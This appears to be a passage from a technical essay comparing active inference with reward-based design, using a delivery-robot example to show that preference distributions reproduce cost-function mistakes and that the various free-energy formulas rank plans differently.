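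When a plan has several steps, their costs add up, so the preferred probabilities multiply and each step contributes its own $-\ln Z$. If every plan has the same number of steps, the total of these terms is the same for all plans and still doesn't affect their ranking. If some plans can end early, each additional step raises a plan's score by $-\ln Z$ (0.87 nats in this example) relative to its cost. This can change the ranking, so an engineer has to compare plans of equal length or correct for the difference in length.

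### The designer's mistake survives

The fast route gives a clean 1-minute trip nine times in ten, so its pragmatic value is 0.9 × (−0.127) + 0.1 × (−10.127), or −1.127 nats. The slow route's is −2.227. The fast route's pragmatic value is therefore 1.1 nats higher, which matches the gap between the original expected costs of 2.0 and 3.1, so the designer still doesn't get the slow route they wanted.

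The mistake may even be harder to see in this form. A preferred probability of 0.00004 for a bump looks close to a prohibition, since it makes a clean 1-minute trip about 22,000 times as probable as one with a bump. But the pragmatic term favours the slow route only if that ratio exceeds $e^{22.2}$, or about 4.5 billion. Raising $w$ to 30 is enough, but the two clean outcomes still have probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. Only the bump probabilities change, with 0.00004 falling to about 0.00000000000008. Someone who checked the preferences to three decimal places would see no difference between the wrong goal and the right one. Listing log-probabilities avoids this problem, but those are just the costs with the sign reversed and a constant added.

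The other faults of hand-written cost functions carry over to prior preferences. A term missing from the cost function, such as one for the force of a bump, becomes a factor that is the same for every outcome. Preferences over recorded bumps also don't cover the bumps that the sensor misses.

The faulty shaping bonus for reaching corridor markers lowered the cost of a trip by 0.3 for each lap back and forth. At λ = 1, each lap therefore multiplies the trip's preferred probability by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. If the robot can make any number of laps, the unnormalized probabilities grow without limit, so $Z$ is infinite and the preferred distribution doesn't exist. An engineer who tried to compute $Z$ would discover the mistake, which is an advantage of working with probabilities. However, most planners look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so $Z$ is finite and the most probable trip is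 the one with the most laps.

Potential-based shaping stays harmless after the conversion, because it multiplies the preferred probability of every route between the same two places by the same factor.

The conversion also works in reverse. A preference distribution with no zero probabilities defines the cost function $C(o) = -\ln\tilde p(o)/\lambda$, and a probability of zero corresponds to an infinite cost. People could still make fewer mistakes when writing one form than the other. An experiment like the one Muslimani and colleagues ran with reward weights, but using probabilities, could test this.

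### When active inference maximises reward

Pragmatic value is only part of expected free energy, so the argument so far doesn't prove that an active inference agent behaves like one that minimises cost. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) derives the conditions under which it does.

They begin with an agent that observes its state directly, knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. They make its preferences proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the reward and β plays the part of λ. Since the agent can see its state, there is no ambiguity, and expected free energy is the KL divergence from predicted states to preferred ones. Written with costs instead of rewards, it is

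$$G(\pi) \;=\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[C(s)\big] \;+\; \ln Z \;-\; \mathrm{H}\big[q(s\mid\pi)\big]$$

The last term is the entropy of the predicted states, which favours plans with varied results. With a finite number of states and steps, this entropy has an upper limit, while the cost term grows in proportion to λ. As λ goes to infinity, any difference in expected cost therefore outweighs the entropy, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy is one with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent takes the one with the greatest entropy, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

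This result covers action sequences that the agent fixes before it starts. An agent that can react to what it finds on the way may do better, depending on how it plans. In the standard scheme, the agent scores every sequence. For each possible first action, it adds up $e^{-G}$ over all the sequences that begin with that action, then takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large λ, this scheme maximises reward when the agent looks one step ahead, but the guarantee doesn't extend to longer plans.

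Suppose the delivery robot has the correct weight of 30, so that the fast route costs 4.0 and the slow one 3.3. A third route leads to a junction, where the robot can see which of two corridors is crowded. The trip costs 2 through the empty corridor and 6 through the crowded one, and either corridor is equally likely to be crowded. Under the standard scheme, the robot has to decide in advance which corridor to take, so it expects the third route to cost 4 and chooses the slow route. A robot that plans to look before choosing a corridor expects a cost of 2, so it goes to the junction.

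A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference removes this limitation. It scores each action by assuming that the agent will also choose its later actions by minimising expected free energy, given whatever state it has reached by then. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large λ, this scheme maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The calculation then becomes the same as backward induction, a standard method in control theory that works back from the last decision to the first.

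Their results also hold for agents that can't see their state directly, provided the agents' beliefs are exactly Bayesian. Practical systems usually approximate those beliefs, as does the sophisticated scheme generally, so the reward they collect depends on how good the approximation is.

The theorems take the reward function as given. An agent that meets their conditions will pursue a faulty reward as reliably as a good one, and failing to meet them doesn't make an agent safer. The robot that overlooks the junction would be a worse planner whatever its goal. Like Sajid and colleagues, Da Costa and colleagues accept that log priors and reward functions are interchangeable. They see an advantage in having the user specify the priors explicitly, because this makes the agent's decisions easier to explain. That seems right when the comparison is with a large neural network whose goals nobody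 can read, but a hand-written cost function is just as explicit.

### Control as inference

Some researchers in reinforcement learning also treat goals as probabilities, in an approach called control as inference. They add an imaginary yes-or-no variable to the agent's model for whether each step was optimal, and give "yes" a probability of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward for that step. The agent then works out which actions it would probably have taken if every step had been optimal.

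*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares the two frameworks term by term. The main difference is that control as inference puts the goal in the likelihood of the optimality variable, while active inference puts it in the prior over observations, as $\tilde p(o)\propto e^{r(o)}$. If the delivery robot's reward is its cost with the sign reversed, the average log-likelihood of optimality is −2.0 on the fast route and −3.1 on the slow one, so the fast route is again better by 1.1 nats.

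Whether the goal enters through the prior or the likelihood affects how the agent explores. With the goal in the prior, the formula contains an expected information gain, so the agent looks for informative observations. Control as inference lacks this term and relies on random variation in the agent's actions for exploration. When Millidge and colleagues built a version of active inference with the goal in the likelihood, the information gain disappeared, and the formula became the one that control as inference uses for an agent that can see its state.

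They also point out that active inference has the drawback of biasing the agent's model of the environment towards its goals, whereas control as inference keeps an accurate model separate from the goals. This could make faults harder to locate, because when a robot behaves badly, either its predictions or its preferences may be wrong. A careful programmer can still keep the two apart, because the preferences appear in only one term of the usual formula for expected free energy.

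Rosas and colleagues show how to alter an agent's probabilities and returns together without changing its choices. For the delivery robot, one such change raises the believed chance of a bump from 10% to about 14% on the fast route and from 1% to about 1.4% on the slow one, while lowering the cost of a bump. The robot still takes the fast route, so somebody who saw only its choices couldn't tell whether it held the original beliefs and costs or the altered ones. Friston and colleagues say that active inference absorbs costs into prior beliefs. This is a legitimate mathematical change, but it leaves open whether the costs were right.

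In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) similarly write that "a sharp separation between active inference and RL would be misleading". They recommend active inference mainly as a convenient way to design agents that choose what to find out.

### Whether curiosity or matching corrects a wrong goal

Still, an active inference agent with a moderate λ does more than minimise cost. It also seeks information and tries to match a distribution, and either behaviour could in principle protect people from a badly specified goal.

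In reinforcement learning, a designer who wants the agent to explore often adds a bonus for novelty and has to choose its weight. Active inference already includes the value of information and measures it in nats, the same unit as preferences. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "common currency". In one of the paper's simulations, a car approaches a parked vehicle, and its model assigns a 20% chance that a pedestrian is hidden behind the vehicle. Without a separate rule or bonus for looking, the car slows down and moves to the left of its lane, which lets it see past the vehicle about a second earlier than if it had gone straight. It then speeds up again.

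The designer still has to decide how many nats each outcome is worth, and λ now plays the role that the weight on the bonus did. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) add, in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a survey of active inference with deep learning, that the parts of the objective can have very different scales in practice, and that engineers may still want to weight them.

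Suppose that the delivery robot's sensors report every outcome correctly, so that ambiguity is zero. The epistemic value of a route is then the entropy of its outcomes. This is 0.325 nats for the fast route and 0.056 for the slow one, because the outcome is more uncertain with a 10% chance of a bump than with a 1% chance. Curiosity therefore makes the fast route more attractive. The table shows the result at λ = 1 for three weights. Its last column assumes that the robot picks routes at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-G}$.

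| Weight on a bump | Expected cost, fast / slow | Expected free energy, fast / slow | Trips by the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 / 3.10 | 0.80 / 2.17 | 80% |
| 24 | 3.40 / 3.24 | 2.20 / 2.31 | 53% |
| 30 | 4.00 / 3.30 | 2.80 / 2.37 | 39% |

With the mistaken weight of 10, the gap in favour of the fast route grows from 1.1 nats to about 1.37. A weight of 24 is high enough for a cost minimiser to take the slow route, but the fast route still has lower expected free energy for the active inference robot. The cost function therefore worked before the conversion but not after it. Raising λ above about 1.7 fixes this, as expected from the result of Da Costa and colleagues.

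Choosing at random reduces the effect of the original mistake. With a weight of 10, the robot takes the slow route on a fifth of its trips and bumps someone on about 8% of trips instead of 10%. But it also makes the robot follow the correct goal less reliably. With a weight of 30, a cost minimiser would always take the slow route and bump someone on 1% of trips, whereas this robot takes the fast route on 39% of trips and bumps someone on about 4.5%.

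Both differences push the agent towards uncertain outcomes, which helps only when the designer wants the more uncertain option. The push helped with the tidying robot, because covering the camera gave a perfectly predictable reading and so yielded no information. It is harmful for the delivery robot, whose bad option is the less predictable one.

Another simulation by Engström and colleagues shows what information-seeking does for an agent with a plainly bad goal. To model distracted human drivers, they gave the simulated driver a preference for looking away from the road, as if to write a text message. This preference assigned a glance at the road a log-probability of −7, so the driver's preferred share of time looking at the road was under 0.1%.

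While the driver looked away, uncertainty about the car's position in the lane grew until looking at the road was worth more than texting. The driver also slowed down, which gave more time before the car could drift out of its lane. So curiosity and the driver's other preferences, including a very strong one for staying in the lane, limited the effect of the bad goal. But the driver kept texting, and when Engström and colleagues lowered the log-probability to −10, it took more uncertainty to make the driver look up.

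Information can correct a goal if the agent is uncertain about that goal. Dutta and colleagues include the user's intentions among the hidden states of a language-model agent, which can ask a clarifying question when it expects to learn enough to justify asking. If the agent prefers all outcomes equally, only the information gain remains in their formula, and the agent asks the most informative question. They tested models on a version of Twenty Questions in which the target was an item from a fixed table and every answer was correct. Uncertainty about a constraint that a real user hasn't mentioned is much messier. The delivery robot has no hidden state for what its designer wants, so it can't find out that $w$ should have been 30, however much it explores bumps.

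### Where published agents get their preferences

Torresan and colleagues report that researchers who put active inference agents into environments built for reinforcement learning commonly use the environment's own reward signal as the desired observation. In these cases, active inference has not removed the work of designing rewards. They also say that researchers have paid "hardly any attention" to how the preference distribution should be specified.

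Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* that prior probabilities over observations allow more flexible goals than a reward does. In their experiments, though, the agent observes the reward as if it were another sensor reading, and its preferences are a bell curve centred on the highest reward the environment offers. One task is to make a simulated two-legged robot run, and the reward is $v - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$, where $v$ is the robot's speed and $a$ the vector of its actions. The agent's preferences therefore still depend on a hand-chosen weight of 0.1.

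The bell curve changes how much each shortfall in reward counts. Tschantz and colleagues gave both the predicted and the preferred reward a variance of 1, so the penalty for a predicted reward is half the square of its distance from the maximum. Two of their tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the bell curve only halves the penalty there. When rewards vary more, it makes large shortfalls count for much more than small ones.

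The delivery robot shows how much this can matter. Its best outcome is a clean 1-minute trip with a cost of 1, so a bump on the fast route is a shortfall of 10, and a clean slow trip is a shortfall of 2. On the slow route, a bump is a shortfall of 12. The expected penalties are

$$\text{fast: } \tfrac12\big(0.1\times 10^2\big) = 5.0 \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } \tfrac12\big(0.99\times 2^2 + 0.01\times 12^2\big) = 2.7$$

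With the designer's mistaken weight of 10, the pragmatic term now favours the slow route, because squaring penalises rare, large losses more heavily. The robot switches to the slow route at a weight of about 6.9 instead of 22.2. The conversion corrected the designer's error only by accident, because the designer happened to have underrated bumps. Another designer who wanted the fast route and had correctly chosen 10 would get the slow one. A reinforcement-learning engineer could produce the same change by squaring the shortfall in the reward function.

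Tschantz and colleagues demonstrated better exploration. Their agent solved the mountain-car task within a single trial, and on the running task it needed much less experience than soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also explored a maze with no reward far more thoroughly than an agent that moved at random. These results are useful, but in the tasks with rewards, the goals came from whoever wrote the rewards, so the experiments aren't evidence that active inference makes it easier to specify a goal.

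In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020), Fountas and colleagues built a larger agent. It combines four neural networks with a tree search that estimates the expected free energy of each action. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) calls it the most ambitious and complete implementation of its kind. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, this agent and the one by Tschantz and colleagues both reuse reward functions from reinforcement learning.

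Mazzaglia and colleagues describe three alternatives. A designer can specify preferred observations, such as an image of the finished task, but images are hard to match and few artificial agents use this approach. The designer can instead specify preferred internal states, if they already know the model or can infer those states from example observations. The agent can also learn its preferences from experience or from an expert's demonstrations, which moves the choice to the data it learns from.

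In the same survey they say that defining the right preferences for an artificial agent can be "problematic". Animals at least have bodily needs such as a stable temperature. They add that borrowing a reward function works well only in a well-engineered environment. This weakens a contrast they draw elsewhere between rewards, which belong to the environment, and active inference preferences, which belong to the agent and go with it into any environment. An agent that prefers high readings of the environment's reward depends on that reward as much as any other agent does.

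The driving model of Engström and colleagues doesn't borrow a reward. They wrote the preferences directly as probability distributions over what the driver observes, which makes it a better test of the claim that preferences replace reward design. For the scenario with the parked vehicle, they used these:

| What the driver observes | Preference | Equivalent cost at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed $v$ | Bell curve centred on the speed limit of 10 m/s, standard deviation 1 m/s | $\tfrac12(v-10)^2$ |
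| Acceleration $a$, in each direction | Bell curve centred on 0, standard deviation 0.5 m/s² | $2a^2$ |
| Position in the lane | Triangle that peaks at the centre and reaches zero at the edges | Rises to infinity at the edges |
| Conflict with the pedestrian | Absolute preference for none | Infinite if there is one |

The last column comes from taking the logarithm of each distribution, reversing the sign and dropping the constants. The four rows add up to an ordinary cost function with a term for each thing the driver cares about. The standard deviations act as weights. Braking at 1 m/s² adds 2 nats to the cost at each time step, the same as driving 2 m/s below the limit. Someone had to decide that these are equally bad. Engström and colleagues say that they set the parameter values by hand and that a later version could learn them from data. *Emotion in an active inference model of human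 driving* (2026) describes a later model in the same line of work, which still scores plans with a prior over the observations that the driver wants.

Engström and colleagues wanted to explain how people drive, and hand-set preferences work well for that. A researcher can strengthen the simulated driver's wish to text or weaken its wish to keep up speed, and see what changes. An engineer who wants a car to drive as it should would face the same questions about this table as about a cost function, such as whether 0.5 m/s² is the right standard deviation for acceleration and whether anything is missing. The table has no row for other cars, for example, because the simulated road didn't have any.

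## Choosing a free-energy formula

A designer who has finished the preference distribution still needs a formula that uses it to score plans. The free energy that an active inference agent minimises in perception can't rank plans, so the principle that the agent minimises free energy in everything it does doesn't settle which formula to use, though many proponents would say it does. Researchers have extended free energy to the future in several ways, and the same robot with the same preferences can take different routes depending on which version it uses.

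### From the present observation to future ones

Computing variational free energy requires an observation. Suppose the delivery robot is waiting where the fast and slow routes divide. Its camera has taken a picture of the corridor, and the variational free energy measures how well the robot's beliefs account for that picture. The value is the same whichever route the robot takes next, because only sensor readings from the trip could distinguish the routes, and the robot doesn't have those yet.

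Proponents usually fill this gap with an argument about consistency. An agent that minimises free energy must also minimise it when choosing plans, so it should expect its plans to lead to low free energy. Because the future is uncertain, it has to use an expected value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) object in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that this argument leaves open which quantity counts as the free energy of the future. Expected free energy is one candidate, but they think another is more natural.

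Their candidate, the free energy of the future (FEF), changes variational free energy as little as possible. The agent makes its beliefs depend on a plan $\pi$ and averages over the observations it predicts. It also replaces the model $p(o,s)$ with $\tilde p(o,s)$, a version biased towards the preferred observations:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

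Like variational free energy, this is an upper bound on surprise, in this case the average surprise of the predicted observations under the preferences. To find out how it treats information, split the biased model into $\tilde p(o\mid s)$, the preferred observations in each hidden state, and $q(s\mid\pi)$, the agent's prediction of the state:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o\mid s)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]$$

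The last term is the expected information gain. It has a plus sign, so minimising this quantity penalises learning. The same term appears in perception, where it is called complexity and stops an agent from changing its beliefs more than the evidence warrants. In planning, it favours plans that leave the agent's beliefs unchanged.

Expected free energy differs by one substitution. It has the agent's belief before the observation where the other formula has the belief after it:

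$$G(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

Subtracting this from the first formula cancels the biased model and leaves

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - G(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln q(s\mid\pi)\big],$$

which is the information gain again. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that curiosity is in the formula "by construction" and doesn't follow from minimising free energy. The subtraction also spoils the bound. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, $G$ lies below the average surprise, so lowering it can take it further from the quantity it was meant to approximate.

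They do not object to building agents that minimise $G$. Exploring may lead to worse results now but better ones later, and reinforcement-learning engineers justify novelty bonuses in the same way. But this justification makes the information term in $G$ look much more like a novelty bonus than proponents usually acknowledge.

The penalty on learning depends on how the designer builds the biased model. Preferences cover only observations, so $\tilde p(o,s)$ also needs a link from observations to hidden states. If the link comes from the agent's own beliefs, so that $\tilde p(o,s)=\tilde p(o)\,q(s\mid o,\pi)$, the information terms cancel. The free energy of the future is then just pragmatic value with the sign reversed, and it neither rewards nor penalizes learning. If the designer instead prefers the same observations in every hidden state, so that $\tilde p(o,s)=\tilde p(o)\,q(s\mid\pi)$,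 the full penalty applies.

### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues then propose a formula of their own. They start from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts match what it wants, and they call the mismatch the free energy of the expected future (FEEF):

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

This requires two models, an accurate one for predictions and a biased copy for wishes. They consider the separation an advantage, since an agent with only a biased model would presumably make biased predictions. Once an observation has arrived, the formula reduces to variational free energy, so one expression covers perception and planning. Expected free energy doesn't reduce in this way. (The reduction assumes that the agent has no wish for the present moment to be other than it is.)

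With the link taken from the agent's beliefs, the new formula splits into

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(o\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big]\Big] \;-\; \text{information gain}$$

Its information term is the same as in $G$, and Millidge and colleagues infer that the two kinds of agent will explore in the same way. That doesn't seem right, because its first term is the corresponding term in $G$ minus ambiguity. The whole formula is therefore $G$ minus ambiguity, which leaves only risk. If two plans lead to the same predicted readings, an agent that minimises only risk has no reason to prefer the one with the clearer view.

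Suppose somebody is standing behind a half-open door with probability 0.5, and the delivery robot can look from either side of the corridor. From one side, its camera always shows correctly whether anybody is there. From the other, glare makes both readings equally likely whether or not anybody is there. The robot expects to read "somebody" half the time from either side, and its preferences give each reading a probability of 0.5, so they favour neither side. The table gives each side's score under each formula. The last column returns to the choice of route at λ = 1 with perfect sensors, and shows how bad a bump must be, in minutes of delay, before the robot takes the slow route.

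| Formula | Clear side | Side with glare | Robot looks from | Weight needed for slow route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future, link from beliefs | 0.693 | 0.693 | either | 22.2 |
| Free energy of the future, same preferences in every state | 1.386 | 0.693 | side with glare | 19.2 |
| Expected free energy | 0 | 0.693 | clear side | 25.2 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0 | either | 25.2 |

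(Scores in nats; lower is better.)

Of the four formulas, only expected free energy makes the robot look from the side where it can see. The choice of formula changes the robot's route only for weights between about 19 and 25. With a weight of 30, the robot takes the slow route under all four. With the designer's mistaken weight of 10, it always takes the fast one, so changing the formula wouldn't have corrected the error.

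### Four versions of expected free energy

Even "expected free energy" refers to several formulas. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) collect four from the literature in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* and try to derive them all from a single definition. They distinguish the forecast distribution, which is what the agent predicts under a plan, from the target distribution, which is what it wants.

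Two of the four formulas are the splits that Sajid and colleagues gave: risk plus ambiguity, and pragmatic value with information gain. Both compare predicted observations with the target. The third formula measures risk over hidden states and adds the same ambiguity. The fourth is the expected energy minus the entropy of the predicted states, where the expected energy is the average of minus the log-probability of the predicted states and observations under the target.

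| Version | Starting from risk over observations | Starting from risk over states |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | the definition | not recovered |
| Pragmatic value and information gain | equal | not recovered |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | upper bound | the definition |
| Expected energy minus entropy | upper bound | equal |
| Justified from a more basic principle | not so far | yes |

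The justification in the right-hand column comes from a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, who assume that the agent's states will follow its preferred distribution at some future time. Nobody had given a comparable argument for the left-hand definition when Champion and colleagues wrote their paper. A designer must therefore choose between the definition that has a justification and the one that yields all four versions. The derivations also assume that the target links states to observations exactly as the world model does, which limits the preferences a designer can specify over noisy observations.

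Champion and colleagues count an upper bound as a successful derivation, arguing that minimising the bound also minimises the quantity it bounds. This is loosely true at best. The gap between the two risks is the average divergence between the beliefs the agent would hold after an observation under the forecast and those it would hold under the target. This gap varies between plans, so the plan with the lowest upper bound may not have the lowest expected free energy.

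The delivery robot shows this when its contact sensor misses half of all bumps and its world model includes that fact. The weight has its correct value of 30, λ = 1, and the preferences over readings are derived from the preferences over states. With risk over states, the fast route scores 2.87 nats and the slow route 2.38, so the robot goes slowly. With risk over observations, the fast route scores 1.53 and the slow route 2.26, so it goes fast. Millidge and colleagues had treated the two versions as mathematically equivalent.

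The four versions agree when observations reveal the state perfectly. Champion and colleagues discuss a 2023 argument by Friston, Da Costa and others, who derive expected free energy from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuation. In such systems ambiguity disappears and the versions coincide. That is a respectable foundation, but it doesn't apply when sensors are unreliable, which is mainly when an agent needs to seek information.

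People can still build working agents. Champion and colleagues state that coherent implementations exist both with preferences over observations and with preferences over states. The problem arises when somebody proves a result for one version and relies on it for another. Proponents of a single objective could easily do this, since Sajid and colleagues score observations and de Vries scores states.

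### Putting the information term into the model

The best reply to Millidge and colleagues leaves the objective alone and changes the model. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, take an ordinary predictive model $p(o,s,\theta,\pi)$, where $\theta$ stands for unknown parameters such as how often the contact sensor misses a bump. They multiply it by the preferences over states and by three factors that they call epistemic priors:

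$$p(o,s,\theta,\pi)\;\times\;\tilde p(s)\;\times\; e^{\mathrm{H}[q(s\mid\pi)]}\;\times\; e^{-\mathrm{H}[q(o\mid s)]}\;\times\; e^{\mathrm{KL}[q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid s)]}$$

They then write down the plain variational free energy of this enlarged model and prove that it equals

$$F[q] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\ln\frac{q(o,s,\theta,\pi)}{p(o,s,\theta,\pi)}\right]$$

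Here $G$ is the version with risk over states and ambiguity, plus a reward for learning about $\theta$. The second term is a complexity penalty that grows as the agent's beliefs diverge from the predictive model.

The proof consists mostly of collecting terms. Free energy contains minus the logarithm of the model, so every factor in the model becomes a term in the score. The preferences contribute $-\ln\tilde p(s)$ and the first epistemic prior contributes $-\mathrm{H}[q(s\mid\pi)]$, which on average sum to the risk. The next prior adds the ambiguity, and the last one subtracts the expected information about the parameters. The remaining terms make up the complexity.

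This answers the complaint that planning needs a different objective from perception. De Vries and colleagues contrast it with an earlier method by van de Laar, Koudahl and de Vries, which subtracted an information term from the free energy when the agent reasoned about the future. They found switching between cost functions inelegant, and software for the method had to support two kinds of computation at every point in the model. In the new scheme, the same inference procedure can in principle do everything. It can also stop at any moment and return the best plan found so far, which would help a robot that has to act by a deadline.

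But the information term is still present, in the model instead of the objective, and a designer could move any other score there in the same way. Multiplying the model by $e^{-g(\pi)}$ adds $g(\pi)$ to the free energy. Reversing the signs in the exponents of the last two priors would produce an agent that seeks out ambiguous observations and avoids learning, and this agent would also be minimising variational free energy. So the theorem shows that there can be a single objective, but the designer still makes decisions about curiosity, as well as goals, when choosing the priors.

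The first epistemic prior favours plans with varied results. For the delivery robot with perfect sensors, it makes the fast route 1.31 times as probable as the slow one, even with no preferences about time or bumps. The second prior favours states that produce predictable readings, and the third favours observations from which the robot can learn about its own model. All three have an implicit multiplier of 1, so a nat of information has the same weight as a nat of preference.

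These priors are also unusual because they depend on $q$, the beliefs that the agent is still working out, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before the data arrive. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that computing and updating these priors isn't straightforward.

### Predictions that bend towards the goal

The theorem holds for any beliefs $q$, so the designer must also decide how to set the beliefs about what will happen on each route. One option is to fix them to the world model's predictions. The complexity term is then zero, and $G$ ranks the routes, apart from the effect of any habit built into the prior over plans. The other option is to let the minimisation adjust these beliefs too, as "minimise one free energy over everything" would suggest.

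With the correct weight of 30, λ = 1, perfect sensors and accurate predictions, the fast route scores 2.80 and the slow route 2.37, so the robot goes slowly. If the minimisation can adjust the predictions, the robot gets its lowest total by predicting that the fast route will cause no bump. This false prediction adds only $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, of complexity and removes nearly all the risk. The fast route's total falls to 0.23 and the slow route's only to 2.14, so the robot takes the fast route and bumps into somebody one time in ten.

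De Vries says the complexity cost ties plans to past experience and prevents overly speculative ones, but in this example it is far too weak to do so. Millidge and colleagues had a similar worry when they insisted on keeping an accurate model separate from a biased one.

A later paper, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), adds a separate epistemic prior for each uncertain part of the model. It also states that proper planning needs a further correction for entropy, because variational free energy otherwise rewards an agent for choosing actions at random. Each addition seems reasonable, but researchers had to notice that the plain formula gave the wrong behaviour and then work out what to add.

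The 2025 theorem was published without simulations, but others have since run some. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) implemented the priors by message passing, a method in which parts of a model exchange local updates without a central program having to search through every plan. They tested agents in a grid world with random movement and in a small maze-like environment that the agents could only partly see. These agents consistently did better than agents using KL control, which minimises risk without a term for information.

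In a later paper with the same title as the 2025 one, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) confirm that the epistemic priors make agents look for information. They also report that the method can run in environments too large for existing active inference methods that store their probabilities in tables. These results support using the epistemic priors for exploration, but the goals are given in the experiments, so they don't test whether goals are easier to specify.

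### An agent that kept choosing one action

The wrong formula can also do real damage in a trained system. *Deconstructing deep active inference* describes an agent built from neural networks for a simple image task. Each image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart, which the agent can move up, down, left or right. It has to bring squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. The reward is positive if the shape crosses the bottom edge near the correct corner, zero if it crosses in the middle and negative if it crosses near the wrong corner. If the shape doesn't cross within 50 moves, the agent gets −1.

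The researchers trained two versions for 500,000 steps. One maximised reward, and the other minimised a common approximation to expected free energy, which added a single term to the same reward. With the best method of choosing actions, the reward version scored 0.99 and the free-energy version scored −0.02. The free-energy version almost always chose "down". It failed with all three methods they tried.

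The added term was supposed to represent information gain. One network predicted the next hidden state from the current state and the action, while another inferred that state from the next image. The term was the KL divergence between their outputs. Information gain enters expected free energy with a minus sign, but the researchers followed a derivation from the literature that replaces the exact Bayesian belief with the second network's output, which left the divergence with a plus sign. As a result, the agent scored best on this term when the first network's prediction matched what the second inferred from the image.

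Always choosing "down" achieved this. With so much practice, the agent became very good at predicting the result of that one action. It also lost little compared with repeating any other action. Shapes that go straight down cross the edge on the good side about as often as on the bad side, for an average reward of zero, while an agent that only moves up, left or right runs out of time. In effect, a formula meant to encourage curiosity had acquired the penalty on learning that Millidge and colleagues found in the free energy of the future.

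The researchers checked this explanation in other ways. They trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added a fraction of the extra term. Even 1% of it sharply reduced the reward the agents collected. They also computed the epistemic value in small tables where every probability was known. When the prior behind the exact belief differed from the agent's prediction and the observations were nearly uninformative, the value was negative, which a true expected information gain can't be. The value rose as the two beliefs became more alike. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 and adding layers to the network that estimated action scores raised the agents' score to 0.94, but only because the larger reward outweighed the faulty term.

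Failure on one task doesn't show that deep active inference fails in general. The same paper reports that the agent by Fountas and colleagues solves this task, although its version of expected free energy rests on two unproven independence assumptions. The failing agent arguably didn't minimise expected free energy at all, but its formula came from the published literature. The researchers tried a version without the extra term only after the agent had failed, and the comparison suggested that this term caused the failure.

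Champion and colleagues (2026) define information gain so that both beliefs come from the same forecast distribution, which they say prevents this kind of collapse. They leave it to others to test this version and work out how to compute it with neural networks.

### What to pick, and how a wrong pick shows

A designer who uses active inference has to decide whether the score rewards information, whether risk compares states or observations, and whether planning may alter the agent's predictions. With neural networks, the designer also has to decide how to approximate the beliefs in the information term. None of these decisions appears in the preference distribution, so checking that distribution won't reveal a mistake in them.

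The easiest way to test the information term is on small cases with known answers. If an agent looks through the glare when a clear view takes no extra effort, the term probably has the wrong sign. If it shows no preference between the two sides, it may be minimising risk alone. A negative information gain means the formula mixes beliefs from two different models. In a trained agent, the warning sign is that the range of actions narrows while prediction errors keep falling. Training the same agent without the information term shows whether that term is responsible.

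Predictions biased towards the goal are harder to spot because the agent's own measures look normal. The robot reports low free energy and confidently predicts a trip without bumps. To detect the bias, someone has to compare its predictions with the bumps that occurred.

From outside, these mistakes can look like a misspecified goal. A designer who sees the robot taking the fast route will naturally suspect that $w$ is too low and raise it. That would work if the weight were the only problem, but if the robot's own inference has led it to expect no bumps, it will keep taking the fast route however large $w$ becomes.

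## Choosing the outcomes that preferences are about

The delivery robot's designer wants it to avoid bumping into people, and can define that preference over the collisions themselves or over the signals from the robot's contact sensor. The choice doesn't matter while the sensor works perfectly and the robot can't interfere with it. Once the robot can interfere with the sensor, the choice can determine how the robot behaves.

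Researchers have attached preferences to four kinds of outcome, and each asks something different of the designer.

| Preferences over | In the delivery robot | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
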